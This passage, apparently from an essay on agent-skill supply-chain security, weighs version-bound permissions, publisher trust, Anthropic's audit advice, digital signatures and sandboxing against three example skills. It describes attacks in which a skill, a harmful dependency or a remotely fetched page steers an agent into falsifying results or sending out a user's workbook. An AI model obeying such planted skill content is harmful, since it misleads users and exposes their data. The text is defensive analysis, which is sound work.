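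Permissions can also go out of date. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) proposes checking, at the moment of use, that a skill's code and all its dependencies have not changed since the permission was granted. An update would then not inherit the old version's access.

### Trusting the publisher

Thompson suggests in the subtitle of his lecture that trusting the people who wrote a program may matter more than trusting a statement that it contains nothing harmful. For skills, a trustworthy author is a reason for confidence in future updates, which no reader can inspect yet, as well as in the current text.

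Anthropic gives similar but stricter advice in its overview of skills. It tells users to install skills only from trusted sources, "those you created yourself or obtained from Anthropic". Very few of the million published skills meet that standard for any one user. Anthropic also tells users to audit every file in a skill, and warns that a trustworthy skill can become dangerous if something it depends on changes.

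Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* recommends that companies do the same for skills their own staff write, and that authors not review their own skills. Reviewers should read everything, run the scripts in a sandbox and confirm where links lead. But a test run shows only what a skill does that day. AIR's skill would have passed while its link still led to Google's documentation.

Anthropic thus treats trusting the author and inspecting the skill as complementary. This seems right, because skills are often short enough to read and even honest authors make mistakes. Anthropic has a commercial interest in naming itself as the one trusted outside source, but there is also a good argument for it, since people who use Claude Code already depend on Anthropic for the model and the framework. A skill from Anthropic therefore adds no new party that they must trust, unless it installs other people's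 packages.

Users also need to know who the publisher is. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* notes that anyone can describe a skill as "verified" or "official", and that enforcement depends on the marketplace. Even a protected name can mislead users about who wrote a skill. Claude Code reserves the prefix "anthropic-skills" for skills from the user's claude.ai account, which can include skills that the user or their employer wrote.

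### What a signature shows

A digital signature gives stronger evidence of origin. The publisher keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures. The publisher's software computes a hash of the skill and signs it with the private key. If the signature matches the public key and the file, the file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it.

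To conclude that a particular person published the skill, the user must also know that the public key belongs to that person and that nobody has stolen the private key. Signatures would then help against the copied skills on skills.sh, provided users knew whose key to expect, and against an attacker who took over an author's repository without getting the private key.

As flyingpenguin points out, a signature does not show that a skill was harmless when its author signed it. AIR could have signed its fake skill, and the attacker who became a maintainer of xz did sign the harmful release. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* therefore distinguishes a signature that only identifies the signer from a signed declaration that the signer has examined the skill and found that its effects stay within the stated permissions. The declaration is more informative, but it still depends on the signer's honesty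 and competence as a reviewer.

### The three examples

The table assumes that the user has already read spreadsheet-tools. The sandbox has no network access and lets commands read only a copy of the input file.

| Measure | Example A | Example B | Example C | What the user must newly trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Contains a backdoored program, but can't correct false counts | Fails unless openpyxl is already installed | Can't fetch the page | The sandbox and whoever set its limits |
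| Confirmation prompt | Shows the line the model wrote | Shows the install command, but none of the package's code | Can show the address, but not what the page will say | The framework's display and the user's own judgement |
| Signature from a known author | Confirms who published the line | Confirms who published the command, but says nothing about openpyxl | Confirms who published the link, but says nothing about the page | The author, and the security of the author's key |

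Example A still works fully in this sandbox, so the extra protection has almost no drawback. Example B needs a compromise, in which the user could either install a reviewed version of openpyxl beforehand or let the sandbox contact only the package index. A harmful package could then still falsify the list of sheets, but it would have far fewer places to send the workbook. Trusting the publisher of spreadsheet-tools helps less here, because the publisher may know nothing about the people who maintain openpyxl.

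For Example C, trusting the author can give the user more assurance than reading the skill, provided the author also controls the help page. The user then has a reason to expect that future style rules will be harmless, unless the author sells the domain or loses control of the server. The agent needs network access to that address to fetch the page. The sandbox can still restrict any commands the agent runs because of the page, but it can't detect whether the new rules make the report misleading.
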